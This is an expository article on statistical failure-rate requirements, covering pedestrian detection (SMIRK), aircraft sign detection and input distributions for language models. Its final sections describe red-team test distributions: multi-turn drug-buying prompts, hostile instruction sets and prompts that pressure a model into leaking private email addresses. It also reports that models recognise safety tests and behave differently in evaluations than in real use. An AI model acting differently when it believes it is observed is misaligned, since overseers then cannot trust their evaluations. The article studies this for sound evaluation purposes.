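# Statistical performance targets as requirements for general-purpose AI

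## What a statistical performance requirement says

A statistical performance requirement limits the share of inputs on which a system may fail under stated conditions. Engineers use such requirements for the parts of a car that recognise things. For example, a camera system may have to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy on a country road in clear daylight. Engineers specify a failure rate because they cannot write what software engineers normally would, a rule that gives the correct output for every input. Developers of language models (the systems behind chatbots) lack such a rule too, since nobody has a formula for a good answer. But language models accept almost any input, so it is much less clear what a permitted failure rate can specify for them.

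The word "pedestrian" is the standard example of a term that no rule defines in terms of pixel values. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which does not relate "person" to the grid of numbers a camera produces. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on formal specifications for perception systems, notes that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of these grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones. To state that a car detected all pedestrians, one must already know where they are, and the image alone does not formally determine that.

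Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that some concepts are inherently hard to specify, citing evidence that rules can only partly define human categories, which also need examples. This complicates certification because ISO 26262, the established safety standard for automotive software, assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each design step against them. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the methods the standard recommends and found that about half, weighted by strength of recommendation, become unusable when no specification exists.

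Labelled images fill part of the gap, but how much is disputed. The white paper treats the dataset as part of the specification. Salay and Czarnecki deny that a training set can replace a specification, because a training set is finite and perhaps unrepresentative, while a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases. These positions are compatible if something extends the claim from labelled images to unlabelled ones, which is what an error ceiling is meant to do. "At most 7% missed" is a claim about pedestrians the car has yet to encounter, and labelled images can support it if they resemble those encounters and show each kind in the right proportion.

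Another option is to specify the whole system instead of the component. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how anyone could specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and recommend instead requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This is easy to write down because it treats all objects alike, but an emergency brake that must stop for a child and ignore a traffic cone needs a requirement that distinguishes pedestrians from other objects. Seshia et al. accept that testing the component still requires some specification of it, and suggest that an inexact one will do.

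### The five parts

A complete requirement of the statistical kind has five parts:

1. a system *f*, in a fixed version;
2. a reference distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each input *x*;
3. a failure criterion, the rule that decides whether an output counts as a failure;
4. a ceiling *p*, the highest failure rate allowed;
5. a confidence level, which sets how strongly the tests must support the claim that the rate is below *p*.

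The failure rate is a weighted count. Take every input on which *f* fails and add up the probabilities:

failure rate = Σ *D*(*x*), over all inputs *x* on which *f* fails

The system meets the requirement if this sum is no greater than *p*. If a system can answer the same input differently on different occasions, the sum runs over all inputs, and each term becomes *D*(*x*) times the probability of failure on *x*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the unreliability of an image classifier this way, but uses an integral instead of a sum because it treats pixel values as continuous. Its *D* is an "operational profile", an older software engineering term for the probabilities of different inputs in actual use. Nobody can compute the unreliability of a real classifier exactly, so the paper's method gives an upper bound on it with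 a confidence level.

Because the definition includes *D*, a system has a failure rate only relative to a given distribution. "Distribution-relative requirement" is therefore an apt name for this kind of requirement.

Changing what counts as a failure changes the measured performance just as easily. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote. When the same three settled the labels by adjudication instead, the same model's measured errors fell by 30% in relative terms. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 19 practitioners from five companies, lists unclear definitions of annotation quality among the reasons why data are hard to specify. A companion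 paper on the same interviews, *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023), quotes a participant who wonders which lane a car is in while it changes lanes, a question somebody must settle before a detector's answer on such an image can be marked right or wrong.

### Domain and distribution

Automotive engineers describe where a system must work by its operational design domain (ODD). *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the definition from the standards body SAE: the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD is a set of conditions that either includes rain or doesn't. Calculating a failure rate also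 requires a distribution that gives each condition a weight, so that rain might account for a tenth of all driving, and an ODD does not supply these weights.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer in Germany has been promised 90% accuracy and hires two testers. One tests 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94%. The other tests 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. Both stay within the domain of cat and dog pictures, but they disagree about whether the system passes. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats. With those weights the accuracy is 90.7%, so the classifier meets the target. Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every class of situation in an operational design domain and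 using the resulting model as the requirements document that customer and developer agree on.

This is difficult. Marko and colleagues argue that nobody can complete even the unweighted description, because anything physically possible can happen on a road, including a cyclist on a motorway. Good development practice can also make the data less representative of actual use. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that if a model does poorly at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. That is sensible for training, but in a test set the extra night samples would lower the score of a car that mostly drives by day, unless somebody reweights the results to match actual use.

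### Average and worst case

A ceiling on the failure rate is an average requirement. It limits how often a system fails overall, but not which cases it fails on. A pedestrian detector with a 7% ceiling can meet the requirement by missing seven in a hundred pedestrians at random, or by missing every pedestrian of one kind, as long as that kind makes up no more than 7% of the total.

A worst-case requirement must hold for every input in a set, however rare, so stating one means specifying the set but not a probability distribution over it. One counterexample refutes the requirement, and establishing it takes either a proof or a passed test for every input in the set. By contrast, a single failure is almost no evidence about whether a system meets an average requirement. Wiesbrock notes that a customer may well be satisfied with a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon once in 10,000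 cases.

Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction for robustness, the property that small changes to an image do not change its label. In the binary version, a classifier fails if even one altered image gets a different label. The probabilistic version measures how likely such an image is, so a classifier that fails the binary version can still do very well on the probabilistic one.

### A published example: SMIRK

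*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete set of requirements and results for a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the out-of-distribution filter, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The car brakes if the object passes both networks and a final check for physical plausibility.

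Three standards are relevant to a system like this. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the vehicle, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the intended function is not good enough. It includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Salay and Czarnecki note that ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development more than on measured error rates, so a team that wants numerical targets must find them elsewhere. SMIRK's team took its 93% target from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in tests that it suited the system.

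The ODD is deliberately tiny. The road is a single asphalt lane through green fields, with clear markings and a gravel shoulder. The day is clear, with the sun overhead. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, who stands still or moves in a straight line at under 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues set four error limits for this ODD. The results below come from the verification data, which the network's developers had not used.

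| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False negatives (missed pedestrians) within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

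The system must also locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm of the true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It must process ten images a second, which it did comfortably.

Borg and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement. The detector alone exceeds the limit on false positives and needs the filter to meet it. Within 80 metres, the filter cut false positives from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The requirement on sequences is that in 99% of them the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image out of five, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The results tables use a limit of 3% instead. With the full system, 2.3% of sequences failed, which is within the 3% limit but violates the requirement as written.

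A performance requirement stated as an average allows misses to be concentrated on one figure. About nine in ten of the misses that the filter added were of a male construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. His miss rate over all distances rose from under 0.1% to almost 4%, while the woman's hardly changed.

SMIRK's documents contain no weights for real traffic, so they don't fully specify a reference distribution. Their data requirements follow the four headings that Hawkins and colleagues prescribe. Data must be relevant, so every image shows a road from a vehicle's point of view. They must be complete, so they include distances from 10 to 100 metres and every angle from which the camera can see an upright pedestrian. They must be accurate, so the box that marks a pedestrian may exceed the smallest possible box by at most 10% in any dimension. And they must be balanced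 with respect to gender and age. Relevance and completeness concern the domain. Only balance concerns the weights, and its purpose here is fairness rather than a match with actual use.

The team generated its pedestrian scenes from a grid: eight human figures, each walking at four speeds and, when crossing, at seven angles from ten starting distances. Every combination counts equally, though real pedestrians presumably cross at 30 degrees less often than at 90. To choose the mix of people, the team looked at Swedish statistics, in which adult men make up 39% of the population and 57% of pedestrians killed. It modelled the dataset on the deaths and then raised the share of women, which left men at 50%. The verification data match neither statistic, since they contain one man, one woman and one child in nearly equal shares.

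The choice matters most for false positives. In an earlier round of tests on separate data, the detector alone produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images within 80 metres, a rate of 0.42%. Nearly all of them were cones and spheres in the roughly 4,100 images without a pedestrian, so the detector mistook a shape for a person in about one in ten of those images. The overall rate was low because the other 96% of images contained a pedestrian. If half the images had shown shapes instead, the rate would have been about 5%, fifty times the limit.

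SMIRK's tests count a detection as correct if the predicted box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. If the system detects a distant child but draws the box badly, the result therefore counts as a false positive, even though braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that errors in single images do not translate directly into errors of the whole system. The whole system can also fail when detection works. In 25 staged scenes, it began to brake at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian in two.

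Besides its target rates, SMIRK has requirements of a different type. The recognition component "shall perform as required in all situations" that the car may encounter within the ODD, and must identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. On a strict reading, these are worst-case requirements, which no failure rate can express. The team supports them with average results on slices of the data, such as running pedestrians or children. These results are reasonable evidence that the component doesn't perform badly on any large group, but they cannot show that it works in all situations, and the 2,972 misses show that it does not.

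### How many clean tests a ceiling needs

The fifth part of the definition is absent from SMIRK's published limits: they state no confidence level. The simplest way to supply one uses a test without any failures. Suppose the true failure rate were *p* or higher. Then each independent test would pass with probability at most 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row would all pass with probability at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

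*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a ceiling of 7% takes 42 tests without a failure. A ceiling of 1% takes 299, and a ceiling of 0.1% takes 2,995. The confidence level means that a system at or above the ceiling would pass the whole series of tests at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being below the ceiling.

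The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws from *D*. Zhao and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly when they treat successive inputs as independent trials. Successive video frames violate this assumption. SMIRK's verification data contain 208,884 images from fewer than 1,900 simulated scenes, or about 110 images per scene, taken a tenth of a second apart. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, so the images provide much less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

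The rule also makes it hard for good systems to pass. If the ceiling is 1% and a system's true failure rate is 0.5%, the system will get through 299 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. One failure does not prove the system unfit, but it does mean more testing, because a plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 tests for the same confidence. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that limits both the chance of rejecting a system at half the ceiling and the chance of accepting one at the ceiling. With each chance held to 5%, a ceiling of 1% takes about 3,100 tests, about ten times as many as the zero-failure rule.

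## How a perception target is derived and what it presupposes

SMIRK's developers borrowed their 93% target from published guidance. It is more principled to decide first how often the vehicle may cause a given harm, then calculate from that how often the detector may err. Car makers need this calculation, but their standards do not supply it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. It notes that ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle's acceptable risk down into performance figures for its components but is vague about how, while ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done.

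*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through a full calculation of this kind for an aviation example. A car maker would need to follow the same steps: set an acceptable rate of harm, allocate a share of it to the detector, and derive a miss rate per image that keeps the detector within that share.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

The system looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and alerts the crew when it approaches a restricted area. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system as a case study, which Pai revised. A neural network checks each camera image for a sign. A counting rule then confirms the sign if the network has detected it often enough.

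Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing alert removes only a second layer of protection. The safety assessment therefore classes it as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, divides this allowance among the components and gives the sign detector 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight meets two such signs, so Pai halves the figure and requires the probability of missing a sign in one taxi operation to stay below 2 in 10,000.

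At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the detector has about 1.2 seconds to find a sign. Detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign. The aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds a pilot takes to react and another 20 metres while braking, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The system bases its decision on 12 images.

It confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability *p*, the binomial formula gives

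P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. For *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.0000468. Eight misses add 0.0000032, and nine or more add 0.0000002. The total is about 0.00005, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of what the objective allows. The break-even point is *p* = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

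A network can overlook the sign in one image out of ten and still be good enough on this calculation. The method is appealing because it replaces a failure too rare to observe in a short test with one that happens often.

The ceiling depends heavily on the counting rule. The same formula would put the break-even point at about 0.17 if five detections were enough, and at about 0.08 if seven were required. Dmitriev and colleagues got 0.19 with a rule of five and a Poisson distribution, a choice that Pai considers weakly justified. A laxer rule also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and accepts that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

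One requirement fits badly with the rest. It limits misses in a series of 12 images to 18.7%, the expected proportion plus one standard deviation, so three misses exceed the limit. If errors are independent, a network that exactly meets the 0.1 ceiling would violate this requirement on about 11% of signs, even though the limit is calculated from that same permitted error rate.

Testers then need to know how many images to use. Pai takes the answer from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average over *n* independent samples differs from the true average by more than a tolerance ε. To keep this chance below δ, the sample must satisfy

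*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance is half the gap between the ceiling and the break-even point, so ε = 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples. If the network misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which is under the break-even point of 12.4%. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative that requires fewer samples. For a miss rate near 0.1, it would require about 6,800.

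### Twelve images of the same sign

Both calculations assume that errors on different images are independent, but the 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, within little more than a second. If the sign is dirty or the sun is behind it, the network may well miss it every time. If the network always detected a sign in all 12 images or in none, the system would miss signs at the per-image rate of 0.1, which is 500 times the objective.

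Less extreme patterns are nearly as bad. In each row below, the network misses 10% of images overall.

| How the misses fall | Missed signs per 10,000 | Multiple of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is independent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The network never detects one sign in 100, and misses 9.1% of images of the others | 100 | 50 |
| It misses 50% of images on one approach in ten, when there is fog, and 5.6% otherwise | 387 | 194 |
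| All 12 images succeed or fail together | 1,000 | 500 |

In the fog example, the images are independent once the weather is known, but grouping the harder images into the same approaches is enough to invalidate the calculation.

There is good evidence that real errors cluster. In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop (1993) studied 30 known faults in two nuclear reactor shutdown programs and found that each affected a connected region of inputs. When the programs received arbitrary random inputs, the gaps between failures matched a constant failure rate. When the inputs changed in small steps, as sensor readings do, the average failure rate stayed about the same, but a program was much more likely to fail soon after a previous failure than later.

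Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, make the corresponding point that whether a learned detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In their example, a laser-based detector misses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is distant and black surfaces absorb the laser. The tracking software, which combines detections over time, initially assigns a 99.9% probability that the car exists. If it treats misses as independent events with a probability of 5%, the three misses reduce that figure to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the figure falls only to 87.5%. Building this persistence into the tracker notably improved its performance with all three detectors they tried.

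Cars use rules much like the one for signs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If errors were independent and the miss rate were 10%, the probability of 14 consecutive misses would be one in 100 trillion. That figure is unreliable for a vehicle that is hard to detect.

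The step from single images to sequences therefore needs its own argument. *The missing link* (2021) sets out a template for such safety arguments, which requires an explicit "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a hazardous sequence in terms of errors on single frames. The expression may differ between driving conditions, because conditions can change how the errors relate to each other. Pai's derivation uses the binomial formula for this purpose, in the same form for all conditions.

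Redundant sensors raise the same difficulty. In a simplified example, Werling and colleagues consider a car that brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. If they fail independently, the estimated failure probability of the combination is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the combination as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. A camera, a laser scanner and a radar work on different physical principles, so the assumption is more plausible for them than for successive images from one camera, but Werling and colleagues adopt it only for a first analysis.

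Pai concedes that the images are not independent, but defends assuming independence because the assumption is used to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Testers must use realistic, correlated sequences and check the system against all the requirements, including the original objective of fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000. A network whose errors cluster would fail that check even if its error rate per image were low.

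This defence is sound, but it gives up much of the derivation's appeal. Meeting the 0.1 ceiling does not show that the system is safe, so the ceiling is a development goal for the people who train the network. The safety claim depends on testing the objective itself, which by the zero-failure rule takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign for 95% confidence, or about 34,500 for 99.9%. Pai also argues that random errors lie between ideal behaviour and consistent failure, and that requirements based on them therefore describe the worst tolerable case. But a network can meet the ceiling per image and still fail more consistently than it would if its errors were random, as in the last three rows of the table.

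Dependence also changes what counts as one of the 26,393 samples, as it did with SMIRK's video frames, so testers need something closer to 26,393 approaches. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much this matters for laser-based car detection on two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tested whether a limit on wrong detections still held when a filter tuned under one condition, such as clear weather, operated under another, such as rain. They reached a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted each continuous recording as one unit. None of those 5 was at a limit they had set as a target. Even the loosest target, 1%, takes at least 368 independent units to confirm by their method, and the thousands of frames in the nuScenes test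 data came from only 67 recordings.

### Systematic failures and random inputs

Some safety engineers object to assigning any failure probability to software. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, ISO 26262 distinguishes random hardware errors, which occur unpredictably and follow a probability distribution, from systematic errors, which have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or similar factors. The standard classes all software errors as systematic. Aviation guidelines likewise prescribe a rigorous development process for software instead of failure probabilities. Pai therefore departs from normal practice by including the network's errors in a fault tree alongside hardware failures.

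*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) applies the objection to AI. Engineers can measure how often radiation makes electronic components malfunction, but a programming mistake that lets two processes interfere with the same variable remains in the software until somebody corrects it. Khlaaf argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not uncover the design problems that cause the failures. The problem is worse for learned models, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

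Pai does not cite Khlaaf but responds to the claim of infeasibility. A trained network that no longer learns gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so its errors are indeed systematic. But nobody knows which image will come next. If images arrive at random, so do errors, and the failure rate is the long-run frequency of errors.

This reply is much older than neural networks. Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher whom Ricque (2015) quotes at length in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, had been making it for thirty years. Littlewood agrees that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur exactly, but when they will recur is uncertain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies similar reasoning to components that learn from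 data: some systematic faults will probably remain, so engineers should estimate how often operation will activate them.

Ricque, an engineer, was not persuaded. He objected that a single probability merges three kinds of failure: the software does not implement its specification, the specification did not foresee the input, or the hardware malfunctions. He is right that a failure rate hides causes, and this is also the part of Khlaaf's objection that holds up better. Engineers cannot learn from a miss rate of 0.1 whether the network has trouble with wet signs or with low sun, but they can use it to judge whether the system fails too often to use. Khlaaf's own risk framework combines the severity of each hazard with its probability, and Khlaaf regards estimating that probability for AI systems as an open problem. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone can obtain the number,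 and less about whether it would be meaningful.

This reply, however, locates all the randomness in the inputs, so the failure probability is only as trustworthy as the input distribution behind it. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that a single failure probability with independent trials is "rarely adequate" for learned components, because their performance depends strongly on context. Herd and colleagues tested a camera-based detector on about 24,650 people in a public collection of driving images, and it found 65% of them. It found 58% on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The large sample makes the overall figure look precise, but the figure depends on the mix of inputs, as does the accuracy of Wiesbrock's cat and dog classifier. Herd and colleagues propose a separate estimate for each situation, weighted by how often the situation occurs.

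### The six premises

Pai's example assumes favourable conditions. The camera works normally, no other object in view resembles a no-entry sign, and nothing tampers with the images before they reach the network. Pai counts unusual and extreme inputs as part of the domain, so whoever describes the domain must anticipate them and estimate how often they occur. Pai also warns that the miss rate may change if the mix of inputs drifts, and that a target therefore holds only while the mix is stable.

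Patel and Jung's results suggest how much an error rate can change between conditions. In one comparison, they tuned a filter on clear-weather recordings so that, averaged over frames, about 9% of the detections it accepted were wrong. With the same filter, that share rose to 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the filter separates correct from wrong detections did not decline, so engineers who monitored only that measure would have missed the change. The rainy recordings also differed in location and traffic, so rain may not fully explain the increase.

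The correct answers are also unusually clear. A no-entry sign is either there or not, and someone can walk up to it to check. Labellers may still disagree when an object is far away or partly hidden, as Czarnecki and Salay (2018) point out in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*.

The objective is also unusually lenient, because a pilot is watching for the same signs. For the most critical aircraft systems, engineers debate targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood concedes that probably no one will ever be able to demonstrate such a rate before certification.

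Testing whole approaches instead of single images can deal with correlated errors. The derivation also needs six premises that no choice of test unit can secure:

1. Engineers can describe the domain, which here means the airports, signs, speeds and weather that the system must handle.
2. The weights of different conditions within the domain are stable, and testers can draw samples that match them.
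3. For each input, somebody can decide whether the output is a failure.
4. An error leads to a harm of known severity, from which engineers can calculate an acceptable rate.
5. Inputs do not seek out the system's weaknesses, as they would if somebody chose them in order to make it fail.
6. The required failure rate is high enough for a feasible number of tests to confirm it.

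## What could serve as the input distribution of a general-purpose model

The first two premises are that engineers can describe the input domain and that testers can draw samples from it with stable weights. The domain of a general-purpose language model is easy to describe as "any text", and a program can quickly check whether an input belongs to it. The weights are difficult to specify, because calculating a failure rate requires a probability for every input, and the description "any text" does not provide one.

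### Why "any text" has no natural weights

A prompt, the input to a language model, is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. The set of all prompts is countably infinite, since prompts can be listed in order of length and the list never ends. A uniform distribution, which would be the neutral choice, cannot exist over this set. It would give every prompt the same probability *c*, and the probabilities must add up to 1, but their sum would be zero if *c* were zero and infinite if *c* were positive.

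In practice, every model limits the length of its input, which makes the set of possible prompts finite. A uniform distribution over that set exists but is useless, because nearly every prompt drawn from it would be a very long string of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and nobody cares how often a model fails on those. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 100,000, so 99.999% of all prompts have the maximum length.

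Another idea is to define the failure rate as a limit. Whole numbers have no uniform distribution either, but mathematicians can say that half of them are even by counting the even numbers among the first *n* and letting *n* grow. A tester could likewise go down a list of prompts and record the share of failures, but the result would depend on the order of the list. If a model fails on infinitely many prompts and succeeds on infinitely many, someone can arrange the list so that the share of failures approaches any figure from 0% to 100%. Whole numbers have a standard order, but the obvious order for prompts is by length, and that brings back the random fragments.

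Any non-uniform input distribution favours some prompts over others. A tester could make short prompts likelier than long ones, copy sentences from web pages, or have another model write the prompts. These are all legitimate distributions, and they give different failure rates. If a model fails on a prompt with weight *w* and succeeds on the only other prompt, with weight 1 − *w*, its failure rate is *w*, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The model has no failure rate until somebody chooses the weights, and the only sensible basis for choosing them is what people will use the model for.

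A uniform distribution over pixel grids would also consist of noise, but real driving conditions determine how often a car's camera records each kind of image. For example, rain falls on a certain share of journeys whether or not anyone measures it. A general-purpose model has no comparable input distribution until people start using it, and then the distribution reflects those users and that product. A developer can define a distribution in advance, by writing a rule that generates prompts, or estimate one from what people have typed.

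### Prompts generated by a rule

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying a distribution of prompts and testing a model on it. The user starts with a graph, a set of points (nodes) with lines between related ones. Each node holds a piece of text, such as a question. The program picks nodes at random, using weights the user chooses, inserts their text into a template and sends the resulting prompt to the model. A judge, which may be a simple text comparison or another model, marks the reply as acceptable or not.

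One of their examples builds conversations with three user turns from seven questions about buying illegal drugs. The program picks one of the seven questions for the first turn, then moves twice to a linked question that it has not yet used. A run succeeds only if all three replies are safe. With equal weights, the conversation that goes from how to acquire drugs without getting caught, to how to find dealers, to safe drop locations has a probability of 1/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/28.

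Nobody could give such an exact probability for a real user's conversation with a chatbot, but this one depends on how the author drew the graph. Adding one more link from the question about dealers would lower the probability to 1/42, even if the model and users' questions stayed the same. In larger graphs, software links questions based on how similar they are in meaning, so the certified rate depends partly on that software.

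After *n* independent runs with *k* successes, Lumos computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for the true probability of success. At 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval satisfy

P(*k* or more successes, if the true probability is *p*_low) = 0.025

P(*k* or fewer successes, if the true probability is *p*_high) = 0.025

Both probabilities come from the binomial formula, so the method needs no approximation and works for small samples. With no failures and the full 5% error allowance on one side, it gives the zero-failure rule of about 3/*p* tests. One drawback, according to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), is that the lower bound on the failure rate is zero when a sample contains no failures, so the interval cannot rule out a perfect system.

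Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on images of a junction rendered by a driving simulator from the car's point of view. The prompt asks whether a right turn is possible, and the correct answer is always yes because the road is always clear. The model answered correctly 83.2% of the time in clear weather (certified interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% of the time in hard rain (3% to 10%). The stated sample size of 200 cannot produce exactly 83.2%, but 208 correct answers out of 250 would fit both the percentage and the interval. With either sample size, the gap between the two conditions is far too large to be chance.

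The implications for safety are less clear. The abstract calls these answers "incorrect and unsafe", but the model's error is to advise against turning when the road is clear. In the paper's example, the model gives poor visibility as its reason. No scene in this specification contains an obstacle, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% but would be much more dangerous on a real road.

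The certificates for rain and clear weather are also separate, and neither includes how often it rains. The model's overall accuracy would be about 75% if a tenth of all turns took place in hard rain, and about 45% if half of them did. Treating rain as the worst case would not solve this, because in a test of whether the car needs to stop, the same model did better in rain (79% to 90%) than in clear weather (49% to 61%).

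Weighting examples equally can mislead too. Chaudhary and colleagues report that another model, Qwen3-4B, has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address when pressed to do so in the prompt. This figure is an average over the first ten examples from a collection of Enron company emails. The model leaks an address with a probability of at least 79% on three of them, while the bounds for the other seven are compatible with no leaks. The 24% is three tenths of 79%, so a different ten examples could easily have given a very different number.

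*BEAVER* (2025) introduces the verification tool behind those email bounds and applies it to a similar distribution, which pairs each base request at random with one of 100 to 200 hostile sets of instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these contexts are risky for each of the five models tested. This figure is useful for comparing models, but it is a share of a collection that researchers assembled to provoke failures. Adding weaker provocations would probably lower it.

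Anyone can read the rule behind a rule-built distribution and dispute it, and a developer can test against the distribution before the product has users. Test runs are independent by design, unlike SMIRK's video frames, provided that the judge and other tools keep no memory between runs and do not change. But the distribution's weights can be as arbitrary as those of SMIRK's grid of test scenes. The certificate is valid only for the distribution in the program, so somebody still has to argue that this distribution resembles actual use.

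### Replaying recorded conversations

Records of actual use avoid that argument, at least for the period they cover. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
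2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each known kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The sample in step 1 supplies the reference distribution for a statistical requirement, and step 4 supplies the failure criterion. The method produces an estimate that a developer could compare with a ceiling, but it does not set the ceiling.

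Real conversations have another advantage over test prompts because models often recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%, according to OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Recognition matters because models can behave differently in tests and in real use, and not always in the expected direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations.

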